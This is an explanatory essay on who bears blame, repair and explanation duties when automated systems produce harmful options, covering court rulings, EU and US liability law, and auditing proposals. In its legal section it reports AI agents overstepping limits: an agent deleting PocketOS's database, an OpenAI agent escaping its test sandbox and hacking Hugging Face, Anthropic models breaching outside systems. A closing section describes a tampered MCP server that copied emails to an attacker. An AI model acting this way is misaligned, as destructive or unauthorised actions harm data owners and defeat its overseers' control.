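But people can acquire duties that aren't in their job description. Someone who digs a hole in a pavement has to fence it off even if nobody told them to. Someone who puts a generator into service has a similar duty to find out what it produces, or make sure somebody else does. Reasonable reliance on other people can weaken this duty. The QGIS developer who left confirmation to the user's application wasn't foolish, but could have tested a few popular applications in an afternoon.

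### Holding the company responsible

Even if everyone who was careless gets the blame they deserve, the total may seem too little for the harm. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank after leaving Zeebrugge in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts didn't hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths.

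List, building on joint work with Pettit, argues that in such cases the company itself can be responsible. To be fit to be held responsible, an individual or group must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and act on those judgements, have the relevant information or reasonable access to it, and have control over the choice. Unlike a crowd of strangers, a company with managers, policies and ways of revising them can plausibly meet all three conditions.

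The condition about information matters most for unchosen options. Perhaps no Facebook employee had ever seen "Jew hater" in the ad tool, but the company held the full list of options and had staff who could search it, so it surely had reasonable access to the information. A company can therefore be at fault for missing something even if each employee had a fair excuse for not knowing about it.

Some philosophers reject this because they think a group has no mind of its own. Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, held that attributing a belief to a group is just an indirect way of attributing it to its members. List replies that an organised company has goals, takes in information and acts on it, and that intentional agency requires nothing more. But List also warns that the undesirability of responsibility gaps doesn't prove that companies can fill them. If an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians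 causes a stampede, and neither the pedestrians nor the police nor the council did anything wrong, there is no responsibility to assign.

Thompson objects on more practical grounds that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. Any penalty also affects members who may have had nothing to do with the harm. When Sandberg wrote that Facebook's failure "is on us", she accepted blame for the company without identifying anyone in it. A company can apologise sincerely in this way and still be an accountability sink. So a company's responsibility is best treated as an addition to that of the people in it.

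Those people may also be responsible for more than it first seems. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that both Thompson and Pettit were too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short. In related work, they distinguish a responsibility void, in which none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it.

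Responsibility in the Facebook case looks divided. One person or team let profile answers that nobody had read into the ad tool, another built the search box that suggested them to buyers, and another set up an ad review that approved ads without flagging their audiences. None of them is responsible for the whole sale, but together they account for most of it.

### Blame, repair and explanation

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) treats responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, a podcast interview with Tigard, distinguishes three sides of responsibility: attribution, accountability and answerability. Someone may well be responsible in one of these senses even if no one is responsible in another.

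In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argued that harm caused by AI involves too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener starts from a lorry driver who takes every reasonable care but, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling to shrug and drive on. The parents are entitled to ask what happened, and the driver owes them an answer. Kiener proposes that a person has to answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, whether or not they were at fault.

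The argument for this borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A parent who has good reason to take the children to the beach today, but can't, still has reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, a driver who was obliged to protect pedestrians still has something to do once that protection has failed. When a self-driving lorry hits someone, Kiener looks for people in the driver's position among its engineers, testers, safety officers, interface designers and users.

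A critic can reply that the original worry was that nobody could be blamed, and a duty to answer doesn't give us anyone to blame. Kiener accepts the distinction between owing an answer and being to blame, and also concedes that having so many responsible people is hard to deal with in practice. If 50 people each owe an explanation, each may wait for someone else to give one.

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. That may be right when every available choice would wrong somebody. But nobody at Facebook faced such a dilemma over whether to sell access to "Jew haters".

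The useful result of this debate is that blame, the duty to repair the damage and the duty to explain it can fall on different parties. People often merge them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* complains that an exclusive focus on who must pay compensation leaves out much of what responsibility involves. (The next section covers legal liability.)

At PocketOS the three quite clearly fell to different parties. PocketOS and Railway share the blame, but only Railway could restore the database. PocketOS still owed something to the car rental firms that depended on it, and Crane helped them although he hadn't sent the command. Crane and Railway both published explanations. Cursor and Anthropic were best placed to explain why the agent acted as it did, but apparently hadn't done so by the time the data came back.

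An explanation of who did what can be valuable even when there is nobody to punish. Thompson wants one even if everyone turns out to have an excuse, and criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately not assigning blame to individuals. The commission reported that "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it, so readers couldn't tell which jobs the government needed to redesign.

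### Blaming the nearest person

Looking harder for a culprit can lead to the opposite mistake of blaming a person who barely controlled the automated system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but thinks the people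 who designed the control room and ran the plant received too little of the blame.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Soon afterwards the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may have been watching a video on her phone, so she was partly to blame, but she hadn't disabled the automatic braking.

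The people nearest an accident are not always blamed for it. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. Elish points out that these cases became public only after months of inquiry, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine was malfunctioning. People near an accident are most likely to be blamed unfairly when the news breaks before anyone has investigated.

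How far up an investigation goes also affects who gets blamed. Davies's newsletter describes four explanations for the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986: engineers at a contractor ignored warnings about rubber seals, the contractor and NASA communicated badly, NASA had relaxed its launch policy, and competition for funding pushed NASA to keep to a schedule. All four can be true, but an investigator who stops at the first will blame a few engineers.

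Asking users to confirm an agent's actions could create many more moral crumple zones. Someone who answers more than a hundred prompts a day may approve a script without being told that it deletes files. The company will then have a record that they clicked "yes". Whether they deserve blame depends on whether the prompt described the deletion and whether they had a realistic chance to read it, and a log of clicks doesn't show either.

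### The "Jew hater" category under three sets of facts

How much blame anyone deserves for Facebook's category depends on details that Facebook hasn't published. The table lists three hypothetical versions of the case, and in each, no employee deliberately created the category.

| What was true before the story broke | Who is to blame | Who has to repair it | Who has to explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
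| Nobody had ever seen users' text produce offensive options | Probably nobody | The company | The company and the people who built the tool |
| Someone had reported a similar category | Whoever could have acted on the report and didn't | The company | The same people, and whoever handled the report |
| A few minutes' search would have found it | The company, and whoever launched the tool without arranging a search | The company | The company and the people who launched the tool |

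In the first version, the argument that nobody is to blame succeeds, because neither the company nor anyone in it did anything wrong. Matthias would see a responsibility gap, and List would compare the case to the stampede. Kiener would still expect the people who built the tool to answer questions about it. The company would also have to remove the category and do what it could for anyone the ads had harmed, because it had earned money from the ads and only it could change the menu.

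This version depends on some far-fetched assumptions. By 2017 Facebook had long had rules against hate speech in posts, so it knew that some of its users wrote it. The T-shirts and the UN Women campaign had also shown four years earlier what could happen when software turned words that nobody had read into options.

In the second version, an advertiser had complained a year earlier and a support worker had closed the complaint, so nobody could say that a category of this kind was unforeseeable. The support worker may not be to blame, though, because under what Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability, people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. If the support worker could delete categories, or pass the complaint to someone who could, they share the blame. Otherwise, it belongs to the managers who set up a complaints process that gave the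 worker no way to do either.

The report would also have made Facebook responsible for looking for similar categories. TikTok was in roughly this position after Global Witness's first report.

The third version is closest to the public record. Typing 100 slurs and hateful phrases into the ad tool's search box, at ten seconds each, would have taken about 17 minutes. It is hard to think of a good reason to skip that check before letting advertisers use whatever people had written about themselves.

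If the search had taken a lot of work, the failure would be easier to excuse, but only up to a point. Fowler couldn't have read ten million products, but he didn't have to list that many. A company that can't check what its generator produces can still make a shorter list or leave the generator switched off. The work required for checking is a better excuse when the options are valuable and the likely harm is small, as with an occasional rude search suggestion.

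On these facts, Facebook was to blame as a company, and at least one person who approved the launch without arranging a check was very probably to blame too. Someone who had asked for a check and been overruled would not be to blame. Sandberg didn't say who had approved the use of profile answers or what they had asked about the contents, so outsiders can't fairly blame any particular person. Facebook accepted the blame and removed the categories, but it owed a fuller explanation than it gave.

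## What does the law say about options no person chose?

Someone harmed by an option like this can usually sue the company without identifying the employee responsible, because companies are generally liable for what their staff do at work. It is usually harder to show that offering the option broke a law. Few laws mention generated options, so claimants have to fit the harm into an older category such as defamation, housing discrimination, negligence or a defective product. Whether the company benefits from the fact that nobody chose the option depends a good deal on the category.

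### Is a search suggestion the company's own statement?

In May 2010, the founder of a German company that sold food supplements and cosmetics typed his name into Google, and the search box suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug", the German word for fraud. He said he had nothing to do with either and that no search result linked him to them. He and the company sued.

A higher regional court in Cologne rejected the claim. It reasoned that the suggestions indicated only that other people had searched for these words together, or that the words appeared together on linked pages. The court concluded that the founder had to put up with the suggestions because this was true.

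Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned this ruling in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). The court reasoned that people expect a suggestion to relate to the name they typed, and that Google designs its suggestions to be useful in that way. The suggestions therefore implied a real connection between the founder and fraud. Because Google's own software had joined the words, the judges treated the result as Google's own content. Google could not use the legal protection for companies that merely store or pass on other people's material.

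But the judges said that Google could be at fault only for failing to take adequate precautions, not for developing or running the software. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run, so a search company generally has to act only once it knows of a violation. It must then also prevent similar violations in future. The judges said, however, that a preventive filter might be necessary and feasible in some areas, such as child pornography.

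The BGH sent the case back to Cologne. In 2014 the court there barred the Scientology suggestion but awarded the founder no compensation.

Five weeks after the BGH's judgment, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. An insurance company, Lyonnaise de Garantie, had sued Google for public insult because the search box suggested "escroc" (crook) next to its name. The court ruled for Google, holding that the suggestion came from a purely automatic process with unpredictable results, so Google had not intended to say anything about the insurer.

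In the French case, the fact that nobody had chosen the words was a complete defence. That defence is reasonable when a suggestion first appears, at least if insult requires intent. It is much less convincing once the target has complained, because somebody at the company can then read the suggestion and decide whether to keep it.

An Australian court relied on this point when Janice Duffy sued Google over its search results and suggestions. Google's software produced the suggestions automatically. But according to a summary by DWW, the Supreme Court of South Australia found in 2015 that because Duffy had notified Google's staff, the suggestions stayed up through human action or inaction, not just the operation of a machine. Google lost its appeal two years later. WILMAP's *Supreme Court of South Australia, Google Inc v Duffy [2017] SASCFC 130*, an entry in a Stanford database of rulings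 on internet companies, notes that the liability covered autocomplete and began only after Google had been told.

Duffy won a second case in 2023. Clayton Utz's *Defamatory Google search results make it liable once again* contrasts that case with *Google v Defteros*, in which Australia's High Court had found Google not liable because the link in question was "content-neutral". A suggestion that adds an insult to a person's name is hard to describe as neutral, unlike a bare link to a news story, which conveys little about anyone.

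The German and Australian courts thus made Google liable from roughly the point when it knew about a suggestion and chose to keep it. This rule works well enough for a suggestion that stays on display and names a person who is likely to see it, but it works badly for Facebook's ad categories, which only advertisers saw, and for a chatbot's follow-up question, which disappears before anyone can complain. It also discourages companies from searching their own options for harmful entries, because finding one creates duties that a less careful company avoids.

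### Does offering a menu make a platform a co-author?

American companies often have a stronger defence. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Unlike under the German rule, a company generally keeps this immunity after receiving a complaint. But the immunity does not cover a company's own content, and a company can lose it by helping to make something harmful, because the statute treats anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of that information.

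The leading case on menus is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. To register, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would live with children, then say what they wanted in a flatmate. They picked many answers from drop-down lists. Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that the questions and the matching discriminated illegally.

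The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 did not protect the required questions. The company had written both the questions and the permitted answers, and nobody could use the site without choosing from those answers. According to the judges, a website loses its immunity if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The company kept its immunity for the openly discriminatory remarks some users wrote in the site's additional comments box, because users could write whatever they liked there.

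In 2012 the same court decided that the housing laws did not apply to people choosing whom to share their home with, so Roommates.com's menu had not broken those laws. When a defendant loses immunity, the case can go ahead, but the claimant must still show that the option broke a law.

A generated option falls between a drop-down list, which the company writes, and an open box, which users fill in. Somebody typed "Jew hater" into an open box, and Facebook's software turned it into an audience that advertisers could buy. In *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), the Ninth Circuit let a case over housing ads go ahead because Facebook had selected the targeting categories and sorted users into them, which made it a co-developer of the ads. That reasoning is a little weaker for "Jew hater", since nobody at Facebook selected the label. A bigger problem for a claimant would be finding a law against selling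 the audience, at least if the advertiser wasn't offering housing, work or credit.

Another appeals court has protected software that turns users' information into something new. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), genuine locksmiths complained that search engines displayed false locations supplied by scammers as pins on a map. The court for the District of Columbia held that the search engines were immune, even though their software had made the pins, because the software applied the same neutral process to everyone's information.

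Facebook's automatically generated pages are a harder case. If someone listed a job or interest on their profile that had no page, Facebook's software could create one. In May 2019 the Associated Press reported on a whistleblower's complaint that the software had made pages for extremist groups, including al-Qaida, and in September it reported that such pages were still appearing. Facebook replied that people could not post or comment on these pages, that it removed any that broke its rules, and that it could not catch every one.

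Facebook could argue that a user supplied the group's name and that its software treated the name like any other employer, as the mapping software treated every address. But the user only wrote one line on a profile and never asked for a page. If the page is unlawful because it helps supporters find the group, Facebook's software added what makes it unlawful. Under the *Roommates.com* test, the case against immunity looks stronger, though no court seems to have ruled on one of these pages.

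Even without immunity, Facebook might well win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that social media companies had aided the attack by letting the group use their services and recommending its posts. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument because aiding an attack requires conscious and culpable participation. Conscious participation would be very hard to show for a page that nobody at Facebook knew about. The defence weakens after a complaint, because the company then knows that the generator produces such pages and has to decide whether to keep running it.

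The rules for recommendations are less settled. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's automated recommendations of videos to a ten-year-old were the company's own expression, so Section 230 did not apply. In 2025 the appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, treated Facebook's ranking of posts as ordinary publishing of other people's material and upheld the immunity. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). Whether an automated recommendation counts as the company's own expression may therefore depend on where in the United States the victim sues.

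### Is an automatic product pairing a defect or negligence?

Several families have sued Amazon over relatives who died by suicide using a product bought on its website. They say that Amazon's software made matters worse by recommending other products associated with suicide in its lists of items that customers had viewed or bought together. One judge also noted an allegation that Amazon's search box suggested adding the word "suicide" when someone typed the product's name. Features like these usually draw on earlier customers' behavior, so perhaps nobody at Amazon chose any of the pairings.

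A claim about a dangerous product normally begins with a defect. In *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026), Amazon argued that there was no defect, because the product was what it was supposed to be and the buyers had misused it. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument on 12 March. The families had sued in Washington state, where a seller can be liable for negligence even if the product has no defect.

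Three weeks earlier, the Washington Supreme Court had ruled in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026), a case brought by the families of four people aged 17 to 27 who died by suicide. A lower court had dismissed the case, relying on a 1930 precedent that usually treats suicide as the person's own voluntary act, so that nobody else has legally caused the death. The Supreme Court held that the precedent did not bar the families' claims. It said Amazon had a duty to take reasonable care, and a jury should decide whether suicide was a foreseeable result of the way Amazon sold the product.

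The families say Amazon had known since 2018, when parents began to contact it, and that it later received a letter from Congress. Two other online marketplaces had stopped selling the product by 2020. Amazon objected that under such a rule, a shop could be liable for continuing to sell a product after a single report of misuse. That is a fair worry, because almost anything can be misused and the court did not say how many reports are enough. But the families describe several years of warnings from different sources, and the court noted that Amazon could still raise its defences later.

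Justice González agreed with the result and wrote separately about the pairings. "Algorithms are not neutral," González wrote, comparing Amazon's recommendations to a shop that puts the same items next to each other on a shelf. González thought a jury could find that Amazon was reckless, or even acted intentionally, if the families can prove what they allege. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a shopkeeper who arranges a shelf knows what is on it, whereas Amazon's software may have paired these products before anyone there noticed. The two cases are much alike once people at Amazon know about the pairing and can remove it.

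Justice Mungia would have gone further and held that sellers of such a product must avoid facilitating its use for suicide, take reasonable steps to prevent that use, and warn buyers.

The families in *McCarthy* also complained that Amazon had removed customer reviews that warned about the product. The trial court held that Section 230 barred this claim, and the families did not challenge that ruling on appeal. The immunity therefore covered the removal of the reviews, which looks more like a deliberate act than an automatic pairing does. The majority in *Scott* did not discuss whether Section 230 protects the pairings, so Amazon may still raise the question.

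Both courts had to assume that the families' allegations were true because Amazon had asked them to dismiss the cases before trial. Neither found that Amazon had been negligent. Courts in other states may not follow them. On 3 December, Fisher (2026) reported in Legal Newsline that the Alabama Supreme Court had said a local company that once sold the same product can't be sued over such deaths.

### Can a company say that the system did it?

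Air Canada came close to making this argument in 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow this. It pointed out that the chatbot had linked to another page of the website that gave the correct rule.

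Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal said this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

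Air Canada's chatbot offered Moffatt the option of making a late claim, which nobody at the airline seems to have decided to offer. The airline had to pay anyway because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A small claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but this one applied ordinary legal principles, so a higher court would probably agree.

California has a similar rule by statute. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, passed as AB 316, has applied since January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

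The law stops a company from using the excuse that its agent acted by itself, but it doesn't make anybody liable. A claimant still has to show, for example, that the company was careless, and the company may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. It could therefore still win by persuading a jury that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The law doesn't resolve the moral argument about foreseeability from the previous section.

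The statute also has two gaps. It defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Fowler's T-shirt script arguably inferred nothing, so the statute might not have stopped him from blaming the computer, though few courts would have accepted that excuse anyway. And if PocketOS sued its hosting company, Railway, in California over the deleted database, Railway could probably still blame the agent, because Railway had neither developed nor used it.

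Criminal law is different because many crimes require intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without permission. Amazon used this law to get a lower court order stopping Perplexity's AI assistant from shopping on its website for users. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. It held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as Techdirt reported, and that the user was the one accessing Amazon.

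The judges also worried about exposing ordinary users of AI agents to criminal charges. They stressed that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's law blog.

In that case the user had asked the assistant to shop. If an agent breaks into a computer when nobody asked it to, the agent can't commit the crime because it isn't a person, and the people involved may lack the intent the crime requires. Two such incidents came to light in the summer of 2026. During a test, an OpenAI agent escaped from its isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. In some of those tests, the models were told that everything around them was simulated,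 but a configuration error had left them connected to real systems.

Techdirt reports that commentators generally think neither company is likely to have broken the hacking law, in part because no human decided to break in. This seems right for criminal law, since it would be harsh to punish someone for an intention they did not have. The companies whose systems were breached could still sue for negligence, but they would have to show that whoever ran the tests was careless.

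The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would make such claims easier. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Its protection would depend on who counts as a third party. PocketOS was a customer of the company whose agent deleted its data, but the car rental firms that lost their bookings were not. The Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

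### Who has to prove what when the records are missing?

Claimants normally have to prove their case, which is difficult if only the company knows how its system works. American claimants can demand internal documents before trial. In many European countries this has been much harder, and a company could benefit from having kept no record of how it came to offer something.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for some kinds of damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were at fault, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The claimant therefore has to show that the product was unsafe and caused the damage, but not that anyone made a careless decision.

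A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that the company may also have to compile or sort its evidence so that the court can understand it. In some situations, the directive has the court presume that a product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. These situations differ in how much the presumption helps a claimant when nobody recorded a decision.

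| When a court presumes a defect | Does it help if there are no records? |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has | Not much, since it can't disclose what never existed |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this damage | Yes, if the rules required the product to keep a log and it didn't |
| The damage came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use | Sometimes, though a generator that offers something harmful is usually working as written |
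| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect is likely | Yes, probably more often than the others |

Suppose a family uses an AI assistant to tidy up its photo collection, and the assistant permanently deletes ten years of pictures. The company has no record of why the assistant could do this without asking. The family could argue that people are entitled to expect a photo assistant not to destroy the collection. If the company replied that the delete command had worked correctly, the family could say that explaining to a court how a language model works internally would be excessively difficult, and that the result made a defect likely. The company would then have to show that the product was safe enough. It might do so with a log showing that the family had confirmed the deletion.

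If a court accepts that a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, it can presume that the defect caused the damage, according to the law firm Covington (2025).

The directive would not help in most of the cases covered so far. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS would get nothing. The German founder would get nothing either, because damage to reputation is not on the list, and neither would people whom an advertiser had targeted or excluded because of their religion.

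The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market on or after 9 December 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction made the start date one day earlier.) Older products stay under the previous rules, but software is updated often, so courts will probably have to decide when an update turns an old product into a new one.

EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by the same date. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five with no visible progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany has since passed its law, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law covers apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December,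 and that consumers can claim for lost data. In a country that misses the deadline, a consumer generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, so people harmed by the same faulty app may have different rights in different countries.

National laws also differ in how they treat harm that nobody foresaw. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several other countries keep this defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out. A company could hardly use the defence for a harmful option that a two-minute search would have found.

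Disclosure rules vary too. Covington writes that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to create new documents from information it already has, whereas Finland's would only let them decide how a company presents existing evidence. A Danish court could make a company turn its scattered server logs into a timeline of when an option first appeared, but if nobody decided to offer that option, neither country's courts could obtain a record of the decision.

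### Can the law make a company look?

The rules so far mostly apply after someone has been harmed or has complained. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for risks before harm occurs. They must assess how their services could spread illegal content, harm children or public health, or violate fundamental rights. They must do this at least once a year, and also before launching anything likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment has to cover the design of their algorithms, including those that recommend content and choose advertisements. They must then take reasonable measures against the risks they find.

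The Act also requires companies to keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years and give them to the European Commission on request. The Commission could then at least see whether an assessment considered what users write in their profiles. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

In April 2024 the Commission used these rules to open proceedings against TikTok over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded users in France and Spain with points for watching videos and inviting friends. TikTok had launched the rewards programme without first submitting a risk assessment, and the Commission was concerned that the programme could be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the programme within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. The Commission did not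 have to prove that the rewards had harmed anyone or identify who had failed to consider the risks.

Somebody at TikTok had designed that programme on purpose, so it was easy to ask about. The Act is less certain to lead a company to find an option that nobody chose. It requires companies to assess broad risks but not to read their option lists, so a company could describe the dangers of targeted advertising at length without searching its categories for the word "Nazi". The Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post. It exempts smaller companies from these assessments, so Amazon's marketplace has to carry them out, but a T-shirt seller with six employees does not.

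## How can an organisation make sure someone answers for each option?

The law can make a company pay for harm or assess its risks, but it mostly leaves the company to decide which staff are responsible for a particular menu. If the company waits until something has gone wrong to decide this, the people involved may have changed jobs, and those who remain have reason to remember events in their own favour.

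Logs can only partly replace memory. A log may show that a script created an ad category at 09:40 on a Monday, but it will rarely show that nobody had considered what users write in their profiles, because there is no entry for a question nobody asked. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records from a system, which show what it did, from records about it, which show how people commissioned, built and checked it. Software can write the first kind automatically, but the second often depends on someone noting down a reason at the time.

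The computer scientist Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) makes this a general principle. For Kroll, a system is traceable only if people can establish how it worked, how it came to exist and for what purpose, including the human decisions behind it.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version was running, what instructions it had and who approved the release. At many companies, investigators would have to piece this together from configuration files, test records and email threads. The researchers propose a single tamper-evident record that lists approvals, exemptions and reasons alongside the technical events, and have written a small software library to keep one.

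Publishing the code doesn't answer these questions either. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) studied about 615,000 lines of code that the social network X had released to show how it picks posts. They found 13 points where the live system depends on something missing from the release, such as a model, a list of labels or a setting.

### One owner for each generator

One person can answer for the generator that produces 50,000 options, even though nobody can answer for the options one at a time. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that to be responsible for a decision, a person needs the authority to make it and enough time and information to understand it. When decisions arrive faster than anyone can understand them, people go on approving them anyway, which the paper calls "ritual review". The paper is about code that AI agents produce and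 people approve, but its argument also applies to approving generated options individually.

If a generator adds 500 ad categories a day and one employee has an hour to approve them, each category gets about seven seconds. That is enough time to reject an obvious slur, but not to find out whether "NPD Group" means a far-right party or a market research firm. The employee would approve every category but understand few of them. As one remedy, Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone responsible for the whole batch or system. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how many decisions are too many.

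The owner of a generator has five things to approve before launch.

| What the owner approves | A question to settle | A case where nobody seems to have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| The source data | What do people write in this box? | Facebook's profile categories |
| The rule | What is the worst thing it could make from this source? | The T-shirt script |
| The filter | What will get past it? | Instagram's variations on a blocked search |
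| Who can use the result | Could anyone else reach it? | PocketOS's token for web domains |
| Which changes trigger a new review | What would make this approval out of date? | Google's map keys |

Some harmful options come from a combination of tools rather than a single generator, as can happen when someone connects an agent to several servers. The combination needs an owner too, and the obvious candidate is whoever decided to connect the servers. An owner who relies on another team or company to carry out a check should confirm that it does so.

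The company should also hold a review when the owner leaves. If nobody takes over within a fixed time, such as 30 days, the company should switch the generator off.

### An internal audit before launch

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a way for a company to audit its own AI products before releasing them. Most of them worked at Google. They call the method SMACTR, after its five stages:

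- **Scoping:** auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm.
- **Mapping:** they record who is working on it and what each person contributes, and start a list of ways it could fail.
- **Artifact collection:** they gather the documents on the data and the model, and note which are missing.
- **Testing:** they try to make the product fail, starting with the most serious risks.
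- **Reflection:** they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers, or advise against the product.

The documents go into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, where American law requires one. The file is meant to let people reconstruct the key decisions later. At Facebook, such a file might have shown who approved the use of profile answers and what they knew about the answers' contents.

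Raji and colleagues also warn against yes/no questions, which encourage people to tick boxes. An organisation can ask "What are the ten worst entries you found in this box, and how did you look for them?" instead of "Have you considered offensive content?" The first question is hard to answer without looking, and a blank answer is evidence that nobody looked.

Ojewale and colleagues build on both Raji and Kroll, and extend the record to cover every change after launch. Bekavac and Mayer point out that SMACTR assumes auditors can question the engineers and read internal documents, so outsiders can't use it as it stands. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation.

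### A registry for agents' tools

For AI agents, Errico and colleagues propose that a company keep a private registry of the MCP servers it has vetted and stop staff from installing any others. The registry fixes each server at the version that passed, and any update must go through full vetting again. In September 2025, someone altered an unofficial server for the email service Postmark so that it secretly copied every message to an attacker. The change reached users who always ran the latest version, but it would not have reached a company that had fixed the server at an earlier one.

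An allowlist then determines which tools each role can use. GitHub's official server offered more than 90 tools, including some that delete files, but an analyst's agent may only need to read. The company's gateway, a program between the agents and the servers, blocks any tool that a server adds and notifies the user. An administrator at the company, rather than the server's author, then decides whether to allow it.

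The gateway can slow agents down, and if it fails it may cut them all off from their tools. Errico and colleagues don't report any measurements of how well their proposal works. The proposal also wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS agent, which bypassed MCP.

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies know too little about their agents to keep such a registry, though they don't directly measure how many do. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) reports on data from more than 3,000 corporate accounts. When the security company Snyk included tools, servers and other components, it found about three times as much AI as the companies' model inventories indicated, so a company that lists only its models would miss about two-thirds of what it runs.

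In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), 21.1% of organisations couldn't account for unsanctioned agent activity. The share that couldn't tell whether staff were using unsanctioned AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year. Snyk and AvePoint, which commissioned the Osterman survey, both sell software for managing such risks, so they benefit from alarming figures.

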